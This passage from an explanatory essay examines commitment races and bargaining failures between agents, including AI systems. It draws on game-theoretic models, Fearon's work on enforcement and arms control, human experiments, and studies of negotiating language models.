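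Agents need not choose at random to produce these figures. Suppose a large population meets in pairs, and each agent either always commits or always waits. With a demand of 60, committed agents do better than waiting ones when they make up less than 20 per cent of the population, and worse when they make up more. If the more successful type spreads, the committed share settles at 20 per cent, so competition would limit the number of committed agents without eliminating them.

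The game also has two equilibria in which only one agent commits. These waste nothing, but the agent that commits gets 60 and the other 40 if the demand is 60, or 90 and 10 if the demand is 90. Each agent would rather be the one that commits, since it would get 20 units more than the other in the first case and 80 more in the second. An agent would give up as much as that difference to stay ignorant of the other's plans, provided the other agent knew about this ignorance and gave way.

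Making conflict worse can leave the agents better off. If two committed agents each get −50 instead of 0, the chance that an agent commits to a demand of 90 falls from 80 to 40 per cent. Conflict then occurs in 16 per cent of cases, and the average payoff rises from 18 to 34. This deterrent works only if the agents understand how bad a conflict would be, and Kokotajlo worries that they may commit before they understand this.

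The device may still be worth having if the agents can't cooperate without it. Suppose each agent gets only 20 without the device, because neither would keep a promise. With it, two agents who both wait can sign an even split. The average payoff rises from 20 to 48 if committed agents demand 60, but falls to 18 if they demand 90. The clash is a displaced failure in both cases, but only in the second do the agents lose more from it than they gain from the device.

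### What economists assume about commitment

Economists studied such clashes long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) credits him with also seeing that bargainers who commit without knowing each other's moves can end up in incompatible positions.

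Crawford (1982) formalized this in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*. Two bargainers announce demands at the same time. If the demands together exceed what is available, each decides whether to stick to its own or back down and accept what the other has left. Backing down has a cost, which each bargainer learns only after announcing its demand. Crawford focused on a version in which this cost is either zero or so high that backing down is never worthwhile, so a commitment holds with some probability, *q*.

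Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, works through a slightly simpler version in which each bargainer's commitment holds with probability *q*. For any *q* between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which both demand 50(1 + *q*) out of 100. They get nothing if both commitments hold, which happens with probability *q*². If *q* is 0.2, each demands 60, the chance of conflict is 4 per cent and each gets 48 on average. If *q* is 0.8, each demands 90, the chance of conflict is 64 per cent and each gets 18 on average. These figures are the same as in the commit-or-wait game, even though the agents there chose at random whether to commit, while Dutta's bargainers always try to commit and may fail.

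Conflict is harder to avoid when commitments are unreliable. Suppose both bargainers plan to ask for 50, and one considers asking for 60 instead. If *q*, the chance that each commitment holds, is 0.2, asking for 60 brings an average of 52.8, because both commitments rarely hold at once. If *q* is 0.8, both hold 64 per cent of the time, and the average is only 19.8. In Dutta's version, every equilibrium carries some risk of conflict if *q* is below one half. Crawford similarly found that equilibria without conflict typically exist when commitments are likely to hold, but not when the chance of their holding is low enough.

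Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker conclusion in a 2008 paper. In their model, trying to commit has a small cost, and each attempt holds with a fixed probability. If that probability is below 1, both bargainers make the highest demand possible. When each attempt holds 90 per cent of the time, conflict follows 81 per cent of the time. If commitments never fail, either one bargainer takes everything or there is a high chance of conflict. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* points out that conflict may be unavoidable when bargainers can commit only before negotiations begin and cannot be certain that their commitments will hold.

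Dutta questions how the 2008 model treats failed commitments. In that model, a bargainer whose commitment device fails has to back down no matter what the other does. In practice, a bargainer who was free to back down might still hold out if they saw that the other was about to concede.

Conflict can disappear if the cost of backing down can take any value in a range and both bargainers see the costs almost exactly before deciding. A greedy demand then makes the other side less willing to back down. Suppose two bargainers are dividing 100 and backing down costs 15. A bargainer facing a demand of 60 keeps 25 by conceding, but one facing a demand of 90 would end up with −5, so it prefers to stick to its own demand. A preliminary paper by Dutta shows that no equilibrium involves conflict if both bargainers face the same cost. The commit-or-wait game doesn't restrain greed in this way, because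 a waiting agent can always concede for free.

That game also leaves out the option of committing to an even split. If both agents could bind themselves to 50, doing so would be an equilibrium, since an agent that demanded 60 instead would cause a clash and get nothing. Chlaß and Miettinen cite a more general result that when commitments are free, permanent and certain to hold, every equilibrium of the original game remains a possible outcome after the players gain the ability to commit. A fair agreement can therefore still be reached, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will choose it.

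Commitments do less damage when they can lapse. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models bargainers whose commitments lapse at random and can then be replaced with new ones. The bargainers start with incompatible demands and reach agreement once one side's commitment lapses, so a clash delays the deal but doesn't prevent it. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster. Kokotajlo's AI systems would not have this safeguard if they wrote permanent commitments into their code.

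When more than two parties bargain, efficiency can depend on the voting rule. In the model from *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, an inefficient equilibrium always exists if everyone has to agree, whereas every equilibrium is efficient under any majority or supermajority rule. This is probably because a majority can leave out a player who demands too much, which is not an option for two parties that need each other's consent.

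### Evidence from people

No observed commitment race between advanced AI systems supports Kokotajlo's argument. His examples are hypothetical, and the economic results are about theoretical models. Experiments with people provide some evidence about individual steps in the argument.

Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs of people divide 12 euros. A proposer offered a split, and a responder set the lowest share they would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In the basic game, the proposer could not see the responder's minimum. In a second version, the responder could make a binding commitment that the proposer saw before making an offer. In a third, both could commit at the same time.

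A purely selfish responder who could commit alone would have demanded 10 euros, since the proposer would get 2 anyway. Most responders committed to roughly half. When both players could commit, both chose roughly half, and responders stayed even closer to it than when they committed alone. In later rounds, players lost almost no money to disagreement in either version with commitments, while rejections remained a problem in the basic game. Being able to commit reduced conflict, even when both sides could do it. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain these choices best.

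They also describe a related experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024). Proposers conceded more to responders who had made credible commitments, as Kokotajlo's argument requires. But knowing about a proposer's commitment did not change the commitments responders chose, which is not how his consequentialists would behave.

An even split of 12 euros is an obvious choice, and most people have some sense of fairness. Agents may find it harder to settle on the same number when they have contributed different amounts to a project, or when one needs the deal more than the other.

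### Whether foresight is enough

Kokotajlo argues that agents face pressure to commit before they have had time to become wise about commitments. A capable agent might foresee a clash and choose a better commitment, but it may have bound itself before it became that capable.

Even an agent that foresees the danger may find the risk worth taking. Suppose each agent in the commit-or-wait game thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other has committed to 60. Committing then has an expected payoff of 54, compared with 49 for waiting. Both commit and get nothing, though neither miscalculated. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues more generally that agents may accept a gamble even if losing it would be bad for everyone. He still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but finds the usual arguments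 for this overconfident.

An agent could stay more flexible by committing to a procedure. It might promise that when it meets another agent, the two will compare what they know and divide the gains by some rule. It could then keep learning about the world without weakening its position. But the other agent still has to accept the rule, and each may have committed to a different one.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt that AI systems would avoid ruinous fights as reliably as people do. An AI system could alter its code to make commitments that humans cannot, and might find it easier to convince others that it had done so. By contrast, he mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which was harmless because she had no way to bind herself to the threat. An AI system might also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason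 to worry about its reputation.

The argument matters most when agents can do each other serious damage. An agent that is much stronger than the others can often take what it wants without bargaining.

### Agents that ignore what they learn

Some researchers hope that updateless agents would escape the race. An updateless agent works out which policy looks best given its initial beliefs, then follows that policy whatever it learns later. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, on tails, pays the agent 1,000 only if they predict that it would have paid them 100 on heads. An agent that decides after seeing heads has no reason to pay. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth 450 on average.

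The same reasoning can lead an updateless agent to refuse threats even without a commitment device, if others can predict that it will.

However, the best policy depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If it initially expects most others to give way, it will bind itself to an aggressive demand. If it thinks most have already bound themselves, it will give in. Two updateless agents that each expect the other to give way will clash, and neither will reconsider when it learns about the other. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so it can start another race. DiGiovanni explains that an updateless agent can plan for contingencies that a hasty agent would overlook, but it still has an incentive to limit how much its decisions depend on those of others. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless himself, and later wrote that he was glad he had been unable to bind himself to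 it.

An agent could compromise by ignoring only some information, such as other agents' demands. But it would then need to judge which information was safe to learn before knowing what it was.

### Making unfair demands unprofitable

Another policy is to accept an unfair demand only some of the time. Suppose an agent thinks that 50–50 is fair and meets another that has bound itself to demand 60. The first agent accepts with a probability just below 5/6 and otherwise refuses, leaving both with nothing. The second agent then gets slightly less than 50 on average, so it would have done better to ask for half. For a demand of *d*, the probability of accepting must be just below 50/*d*, which is 5/9 for a demand of 90.

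If every waiting agent follows this policy, and everyone knows it, the race in the commit-or-wait game ends. An agent that commits to demanding 60 gets just under 50 against a waiting agent and nothing against another committed agent. An agent that waits gets 50 against another waiting agent and about 33 against a committed one. Waiting is better whatever the other agent does, so both wait and get 50.

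If the threat of refusal fails to deter the demand, an agent that follows the policy and sometimes refuses gets 7 units less on average than one that always accepts the remaining 40. A consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense would therefore accept every time, unless it had bound itself to the policy or needed to protect its reputation. Kokotajlo's argument does not apply to agents that value fairness enough to refuse anyway, but it is unclear whether developers will build such AI systems.

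The policy deters only agents that take it into account before they commit. If an agent has already bound itself to demand 60 without considering how others might respond, both sides will get nothing in about one meeting in six. Defenders reply that the refusals still discourage agents that have not yet committed. But an agent that thinks 60 is its fair share could use the same reasoning to adopt a policy of punishing anyone who insists on 50, and each side would then see the other as the aggressor.

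### Refusing to look

An agent can also protect itself by not finding out what others have committed to. If one driver in Chicken wears a blindfold, the other gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. If both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel, but each still has to decide whether to swerve, and they may both drive straight.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, used this idea to argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid the problem. According to the post, an agent's main deadline is the moment it examines the other's commitment. Until then, it can take its time working out a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other's.

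The post also proposes penalties that grow with the size of the clash. Suppose each side demands 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, so the small clash destroys 6 per cent of the pie instead of all of it. If both demanded 60 per cent, the same rule would leave each with 20 per cent. Safe Pareto improvements are also meant to make clashes less damaging. They are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off.

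Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose an agent adds an exception to its commitment, promising to give way to any opponent that bound itself before it could have known about the exception. Such an opponent can't have committed because of the exception, so adding it seems to avoid a fight with no downside. But if careful agents all add this exception, agents that commit without thinking about the careful ones will get what they demand. Agents would then benefit again from committing early and in ignorance, and the race may return. The author had also become less sure that an agent could think carefully about its own commitment without accidentally predicting the other's. The proposed penalties might still keep small clashes from becoming disasters.

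### Delaying when commitments take effect

A different proposal would give agents time to discover a clash before their commitments become binding. Agents would publish commitments through a shared system that records the time, such as a blockchain network or an international body. Each commitment would remain tentative for a fixed period, during which the agent could decide whether to withdraw it. Agents would submit these decisions in encrypted form and reveal them only after the period ended. An agent that published later could make its decision depend on the earlier agent's, but not the other way round.

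Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and each publishes a binding demand for 60, one a second after the other. The later agent can submit the instruction "withdraw my demand unless the other agent withdraws". If the earlier agent keeps its demand, the later agent's demand is withdrawn and it accepts 40. The split is unequal, but both agents would get nothing if both demands stood.

According to the proposal, a delay would start new races unless further rules prevented them. If agents could end the tentative period early, each would hurry to do so. Agents would also want to reveal their decisions early to put pressure on others, so the proposal lets anyone who learns a decision too soon cancel the commitment. Even submitting an encrypted decision very quickly might suggest that the agent did not plan to withdraw, so a minimum waiting time might be needed. The aim is to leave only the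 race to publish first.

Agents could still spend a lot on that race. With demands of 60, publishing first is worth 20 units more than publishing second. If agents can buy speed and the bigger spender always wins, auction theory predicts that the two will spend a total of 20 units on average. That leaves each with an average of 40, less than the 48 it could expect in the original commit-or-wait game. Drawing lots to decide who counts as first would remove the reason to spend on speed, and each would get 50 on average.

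The later agent may also refuse to withdraw, hoping that a reputation for ruthlessness will make others give way in future. And agents may get around the secrecy rule. For example, an agent could announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted go-between to submit it. Others would then believe the announcement but have no proof they could use to cancel the commitment. The author thinks the hardest part would be getting agents to use the system at all, because those with an easy and credible way to bind themselves elsewhere could avoid the delay.

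## Enforceable agreements: from cheating to disputes over terms

Reliable enforcement of whatever contract two agents sign is enough for disputes over its terms to be possible, even if neither agent commits to a demand before talks begin.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an enforceable contract can secure mutual cooperation, but the players could also agree to other contracts. If a contract can require them to alternate between outcomes or draw lots, it could have the first player cooperate in every round and the second in one round out of three. The first player then averages 1, no worse than under mutual defection, and the second averages 4.33. No other contract would be better for both. A range of efficient contracts lies between this one and its mirror image, giving either player anything from 1 to about 4.33. Side payments would widen the range.

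Each player gains 2 by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but a player's best efficient contract is worth 3.33 more to them than their worst. Once contracts are binding, the players may therefore care more about which contract they sign than about getting the equal contract instead of no contract. The equal contract is an obvious choice here because the players are in identical positions, but firms and states rarely are.

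### Holding out for the better deal

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argued that almost every attempt at international cooperation involves both a coordination problem and a Prisoner's Dilemma. Other scholars had tended to treat each issue as one or the other. States can write an arms or trade treaty in many ways, and they have to settle on one before they can enforce it against cheating.

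In his model, two states can cooperate under either of two deals, *x* or the smaller *y*. A deal *z* gives state 1 a payoff of *z* per unit of time and state 2 a payoff of 1 − *z*, so state 1 prefers *x* and state 2 prefers *y*. Until one accepts the other's preferred deal, they don't cooperate, and they lose *c*₁ and *c*₂ per unit of time. They then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under the chosen deal. A state that cheats gets *a*, which is more than 1, until the other notices. Both then defect permanently and again lose *c*₁ and *c*₂.

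The states discount the future at a rate *r*. When *r* is small, they care about later payoffs almost as much as present ones, and political scientists say that the shadow of the future is long. If cheating takes a time Δ to detect, the states will keep to a deal *z* when

*r*Δ ≤ the smaller of ln[(*a* + *c*₁)/(*a* − *z*)] and ln[(*a* + *c*₂)/(*a* − 1 + *z*)]

The first expression ensures that state 1 doesn't gain by cheating, and the second does the same for state 2. Suppose *a* is 1.5, each state's cost of non-cooperation is 0.2, and cheating takes two time units to detect. The table shows which deals would then hold.

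| Discount rate | Smallest share that keeps a state honest | Deals that hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0 | All |

At a rate of 0.3, each state would need more than half, so no deal is enforceable. The states have no reason to bargain seriously, since either can hold out forever or sign anything without meaning to keep it. Greater patience and better monitoring are both remedies for cheating, but they also make more deals enforceable, including very unequal ones, which gives the states more to disagree about.

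Now suppose each state gets 0.7 per unit of time under the deal it prefers and 0.3 under the other, and both deals are enforceable. Each state decides how long to hold out, hoping that the other will concede first. Economists call this a war of attrition. The difference between the deals is 0.4 per unit of time, which is worth 4 in total at a discount rate of 0.1 and 40 at a rate of 0.01. While holding out, each state loses 0.5 per unit of time, which is the 0.3 it would get under the worse deal plus a loss of 0.2 from non-cooperation.

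In an equilibrium with delay, each state is just willing to keep waiting. With a prize of 4, this requires the other state to concede at a rate of 0.125 per unit of time, since 0.125 × 4 is 0.5. With a prize of 40, a rate of 0.0125 is enough. Either state's concession ends the dispute, so agreement comes at twice these rates, after an average of 4 time units in the first case and 40 in the second. Fearon's general formula for the expected delay is

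(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

As *r* approaches zero, the delay grows without limit. When the states value the future more, the better deal is worth more to them and they lose less by waiting, so both hold out longer. In the model, a dispute over which agreement to enforce replaces cheating. The states would have nothing to argue over if neither deal could hold.

### What the delay costs

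In equilibria where neither state concedes at the very start, delay takes away a share (*x* − *y*)/(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂) of the states' discounted gains from cooperation. This share does not depend on the discount rate, so patient states that wait ten times as long lose no more of those gains by their own valuation, because each unit of waiting matters a tenth as much to them. The formula is calculated from Fearon's concession rates and is not a result he reports.

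| The two deals | Expected delay at *r* = 0.1 | Expected delay at *r* = 0.01 | Share of gains lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.8 | 7.7 | 7% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 4 | 40 | 29% |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | 10 | 100 | 50% |

The loss is also smaller than the loss from never cooperating. With deals of 0.7 and 0.3, tossing a coin and starting at once would give each state an average of 0.5 per unit of time. The war of attrition reduces this to the equivalent of 0.3, what a state would get by conceding immediately. Permanent non-cooperation would give each state −0.2. Enforcement therefore leaves both states better off in this model, even when they waste years arguing over terms. This could change if the dispute led to something worse than the old stalemate, such as a war.

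People outside the talks may lose more from delay. Suppose an arms race steadily harms a third country that discounts the future at a rate of 0.1. If the two rivals discount at the same rate, the third country loses 29 per cent of what it would gain from an immediate agreement. If the rivals discount at 0.01, it loses 80 per cent, because the harm lasts ten times as long on average and the rivals' patience does not lessen it.

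This delay isn't inevitable. The game also has equilibria in which one state concedes at once because it expects the other to hold out. The states then lose nothing to delay, but the terms are unequal. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach. Even in equilibria with delay, the states can agree quickly if their losses from non-cooperation are large compared with the difference between the deals. Fearon gives an example in which each state loses 5 per unit of time without a deal and the better deal is worth only 1 more than the worse one. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the states agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time, even in the slowest equilibrium.

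When neither state knows how much the other loses from non-cooperation, a state can also hold out to show that its own loss is small. In this version of the model, each state's loss is between 1 and 2, and one deal gives state 1 everything while the other gives it nothing. At a discount rate of 0.1, a state with a loss of 1.5 plans to hold out for about 4 time units, and one with a loss of 1.1 for about 17. The state that loses less from non-cooperation gets the deal it prefers, but the delay hurts both. At a discount rate of 0.01, they again hold out ten times as long.

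### If the states can offer compromises

The model's most restrictive assumption is that the states can choose between only two deals. Fearon acknowledges that they could usually agree on something in between, although a government that has to win over its own ministries and interest groups may find it hard to put together a new offer.

When bargainers can propose any division and know each other's payoffs, the standard models predict immediate agreement at any discount rate, so placing more weight on the future causes no delay. With private information, the prediction is less clear. Under fairly narrow conditions, with one side making all the offers and only the other holding private information, agreement becomes almost immediate as the loss from waiting shrinks. In some equilibria of other models, the expected delay instead grows without limit. Bargainers in these equilibria delay to show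 that they need a good offer, and when waiting hurts them less, they must wait longer to be convincing.

Being able to compromise may therefore reduce the number of long standoffs, but it doesn't rule them out. Accordingly, Fearon expects a long shadow of the future to cause costly standoffs only in some cases.

### Arms treaties and trade rounds

American and Soviet arms control is the closest historical match to the model. In the 1950s, the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections, and American governments argued that arms agreements would be unenforceable without them. Fearon describes the bargaining of that period as not serious. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, was more interested in winning over public opinion. The first major success, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, covered nuclear tests that each side could easily detect.

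Satellites then made it possible to monitor missile deployments, and the two governments began the negotiations that led to the SALT I agreement of 1972. Some American senators and military leaders still raised doubts about monitoring, but the main obstacles were disagreements over the number and placement of anti-missile systems, which missiles to count, and how many each side could have. Better monitoring seems to have shifted the main problem from the risk of cheating to disagreement over terms.

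But the dispute over terms may have come first. In a memo of June 1955, Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage without getting enough in return. Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out for better terms in a wider Cold War contest. If he is right, disagreement over terms was already holding up arms control before satellites solved the monitoring problem, and the satellites exposed this obstacle more than they created it. Another political scientist, Matthew Evangelista, thinks that most American officials of the time preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine, which would mean that the two sides had no acceptable deal to argue over.

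Fearon's trade cases come from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose negotiating rounds lasted years. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times while each waited for the other to back down over farm subsidies. Fearon argues that they bargained so hard because they expected the agreement to bind them.

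One would expect the same cases even if enforcement had no effect on how hard states bargain. States negotiate seriously only when they think they can enforce the result, so researchers who study serious negotiations will find many arguments over terms and few over cheating. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom add that states may limit themselves to modest agreements because they could not enforce ambitious ones. Fearon recognises this problem, so he looks at arms control over two decades instead of a single treaty.

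Fearon also compares agreements by how long the parties expect them to last. Settlements of borders and civil wars are supposed to last indefinitely, and the disputes often last for years. Governments that want to steady a currency for a few months tend to agree quickly. The pattern fits the model, but border disputes differ from currency negotiations in many other ways, and Fearon acknowledges that discount rates are hard to measure. Civil wars can also continue because of an enforcement problem, in which each side fears that the other will break the settlement.

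Governments may likewise bargain harder over an institution's rules the longer they expect those rules to last. A monetary union, for example, is more contentious to design than a single intervention in currency markets. Talks with many members have a safeguard against this, because the others can go ahead without a member that holds out. When negotiations with Britain over the Single European Act stalled, the French and German leaders raised the prospect of a free trade area of their own. Existing institutions can also help, because past agreements suggest obvious terms for new ones and governments don't want to be blamed for a collapse.

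### When one side is about to become stronger

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) reports an experiment with 72 students that varied the shadow of the future, or how likely people were to meet again. It found some evidence that people reach fewer agreements when another meeting is more likely.

In each period, one player offered the other a share of a resource worth 1. If the second player refused, each lost 0.2 and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for that period and all later ones. The first player's chance of winning the lottery was 30 per cent in the first period and 70 per cent from then on. After each period, play continued with a probability of 0.7 in half of the sessions and 0.3 in the other half.

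The second player has the advantage only in the first period. Suppose play is likely to continue and the first player makes its largest possible offer, the whole resource for one period. After that, the second player can expect only 0.24 per period, so accepting is worth 1.56. Refusing leads to a fight, which gives the second player a 70 per cent chance of owning the resource for an average of 3.33 periods. This is worth 2.13 after subtracting the cost of fighting, so the second player should refuse any offer. If play is unlikely to continue, accepting the whole resource for one period is worth 1.07 and refusing is worth only 0.80, so a generous offer can prevent the fight.

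Each student met a series of opponents and then went through the series again. In the first series, students refused about the same proportion of first-period offers in both kinds of session, 54 per cent when play was likely to continue and 55 per cent when it wasn't. In the second series, they refused 63 and 51 per cent. That difference alone is weak evidence (one-sided *p* = 0.08). The difference was clearer for offers of 0.7 or more, which students refused 61 per cent of the time when play was likely to continue and 35 per cent when it wasn't. The effect seems to grow as people learn the game, but it was much smaller than the theory predicted.

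Tingley's players fought because the first player couldn't promise to be generous after becoming stronger. A contract that fixed the later shares would have removed the reason to fight. In Fearon's model, by contrast, states hold out because they expect the agreement to be kept. The experiment therefore supports the general point that a long shadow of the future can make bargaining harder, but doesn't show that enforcement leads to disputes over terms.

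### Two fair rules and no deal

In Fearon's model, each state wants as much as it can get. Bargaining can also fail when both sides want a fair agreement but disagree about what is fair.

Suppose two companies can sign a contract that gives them gains of *u*₁ and *u*₂ over having no deal. The second company can gain at most 1, and the contract must also satisfy *u*₂ ≤ 2 − 2*u*₁. The first company can therefore gain up to 0.5 without reducing the second's maximum gain. Beyond that, any further gain for the first company reduces the second's maximum by twice as much.

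In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Here that is (0.5, 1), with a product of 0.5. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, and making that fraction as large as possible. Each company could gain at most 1, so under this rule each would get 0.67.

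The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both treat the two sides impartially and leave no gains unused. But if the first company insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and demands 0.67, while the second insists on the Nash solution and demands 1, there is no deal and both get nothing. Giving the first company 0.67 would leave only 0.67 for the second. If they had tossed a coin to choose between the rules, the first company would have received 0.58 on average and the second 0.83.

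Each company can defend its preferred rule without mentioning its own interests. The second can point out that moving from Nash's solution to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution takes 0.33 from one side to give the other only 0.17. It can also object that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on deals nobody would sign. If a law banned any contract that gave the first company more than 0.75, the deal of 0.67 each would still be legal, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would move to (0.6, 0.8), while Nash's would stay the same.

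The first company can object to how Nash's rule divides additional gains. Suppose the companies could originally reach only gains that added up to 1, and both rules would have given them 0.5 each. A new technology then makes the larger gains possible. Under Nash's rule, the second company gets the entire improvement, whereas under the other rule both companies benefit.

Neither company is cheating, and a court that enforced every contract perfectly couldn't help them, because they have no contract to enforce.

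### Learning agents with different standards

Two developers could build this disagreement into their AI systems without realising it. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls the problem normative disagreement and tests it with agents that learned to play simple games. The agents' developers might have trained them to follow different standards of what is best for the group.

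In one of the games, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. An agent that maximises the total payoff will choose B, which gives 5 rather than 4. An agent that cares most about the worse-off player will choose S. Tossing a coin between the two outcomes gives the players an average of 3 and 1.5, and the product of their payoffs is then higher than under either B or S. Each of the three outcomes can therefore be justified, and neither player can gain by deliberately failing to match the other.

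Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents separately and then had agents from different pairs play each other. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and another game with one obvious way to cooperate, these agents usually cooperated. In games with several ways to cooperate, they did slightly worse when they had learned the same standard and much worse when they had learned different ones. Methods that solved the social dilemma left agents unable to agree on how to share the benefits.

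Cooperating until the other player cheats, then punishing it, had worked in the simpler games but made the problem worse in a game where two agents collected coins on a grid. The agents could collect some coins only by acting together, and these coins benefited one agent more than the other. An agent that wanted a more equal result would sometimes take a coin for itself to compensate. An agent with a different standard of fairness mistook some of these moves for cheating and punished them.

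Agents then received a list of acceptable standards. If an agent saw its opponent following a different standard on the list, it picked a new one for itself, at random in the main tests. It punished only behaviour that fitted none of the listed standards. Pairs whose lists overlapped came close to the best results available, while pairs whose lists didn't overlap still failed. But flexible agents were easy to exploit. If one agent accepts two standards and its opponent accepts only one of them, they end up using the opponent's. Each developer therefore has a reason to include several standards, to avoid failure, but also a reason to leave out those that favour the other side.

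These were small games in which each agent knew the other's payoffs and the researchers wrote the list of standards. Negotiating companies usually hide what a deal is worth to them. An agent might then claim to follow whichever standard suited it, and its opponent would find it harder to tell an honest disagreement from an excuse.

### Deadlock between language-model negotiators

Language models can also get stuck in negotiations, though not always because they disagree about terms. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of models that buy and sell consumer goods for people, found that most deadlocks occurred because agents kept negotiating for too long. Buyers often kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. The study found this mainly among weaker models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. If the budget is below the seller's minimum, no price suits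 both sides, and the buyer's mistake is failing to walk away.

Disputes over shares are easier to see in an experiment from *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026). Two copies of Gemma3-12B, a small Google model, divided road space between self-driving and human-driven vehicles. They had five rounds to make demands that added up to no more than the whole road. If they failed, each group of vehicles got a share in proportion to its traffic, but the delay made that share worth about a third less than if they had agreed in the first round.

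The agents in Zhou and colleagues' study failed to agree in 330 of 1,080 trials. They generally agreed more often when at least one had instructions to consider the needs of both groups. They agreed less often when the two groups had equal amounts of traffic, even though an even split would seem the obvious choice. In every trial without an agreement, at least one agent had raised its demand straight after the other pressed or dismissed it. This happened in only 2.7 per cent of the trials that ended in agreement. But raising a demand itself makes agreement harder, so the comparison doesn't show that hostile messages caused the failures.

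Instructions matter in simpler games too. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), language models played a game in which two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. Coordination dropped sharply when the agents were given selfish personalities, but gradually improved over repeated rounds.

Other experiments suggest that models are more likely to accept a poor deal than to refuse a good one. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers, while programs designed to maximise their gains often refused. The models in *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reached agreements easily but had trouble finding efficient and fair ones. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes two agents that disagreed over a scarce resource and settled on a safe 5–5 split without fully comparing more valuable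 plans. Splitting things equally by habit can prevent a deadlock but still waste some of the gains.

Voting is another way to choose between proposals. In *CoopEval* (2026), language-model players propose payment contracts and then vote on which one to put forward. But with only two players, the vote ties if each approves only its own proposal.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, with 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment for a product, and only the buyer had information about likely demand. The agents agreed in 98.9 per cent of cases, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. They lost 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gains through this delay, depending on how much the researchers discounted later rounds.

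More capable models took slightly longer but agreed on more efficient contracts. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest never did. A high rate of agreement can therefore be a bad sign, because one side should have refused some of those contracts.

None of these experiments compared negotiations over enforceable and unenforceable contracts, so they don't show that enforcement caused the failures. Liang and Xu did find that bargaining took longer when they removed discounting from the agents' instructions. This matches half of Fearon's argument, because the agents lost less by waiting. The other half, that a lasting treaty is more valuable to a patient agent, doesn't apply to a single contract.

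In the experiment, the patience levels in the agents' instructions affected how they divided the gains far more than the models' capability did. A firm can tell its agent to act as if delay costs less than it really does, and Liang and Xu found that choosing the patience level well could noticeably raise the firm's payoff. The best level depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. If both firms make their agents more patient, hoping for better terms, the agents may hold out longer, and the firms will bear the real cost of the delay.

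## Contracts that agents write and execute themselves

Disputes over terms might disappear if agents could write any contract they liked without effort or expense. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that when property rights are clear and bargaining takes no effort or money, the people involved in a harm will agree on an efficient outcome. Suppose smoke from a steel mill costs a nearby laundry 10 a day, and a filter would cost the mill 6 a day. If the law allows the smoke, the laundry can pay the mill between 6 and 10 a day to fit the filter. If the law forbids it, the mill will pay for the filter itself. The mill fits the filter either way, and the law affects only who pays.

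Finding the other party, negotiating and drafting often cost more than a small deal is worth. AI agents could lower these costs. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) proposes that agents negotiate access to copyrighted works, and payment for it, on behalf of creators and users. The paper counts about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026, and the ones it describes mostly involve large media companies. Lower costs might bring in individual writers and musicians. But Jurcys and Fenwick also expect the agents to miscoordinate, clash and collude, and want institutions to supervise them.

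### When offers of payment make things worse

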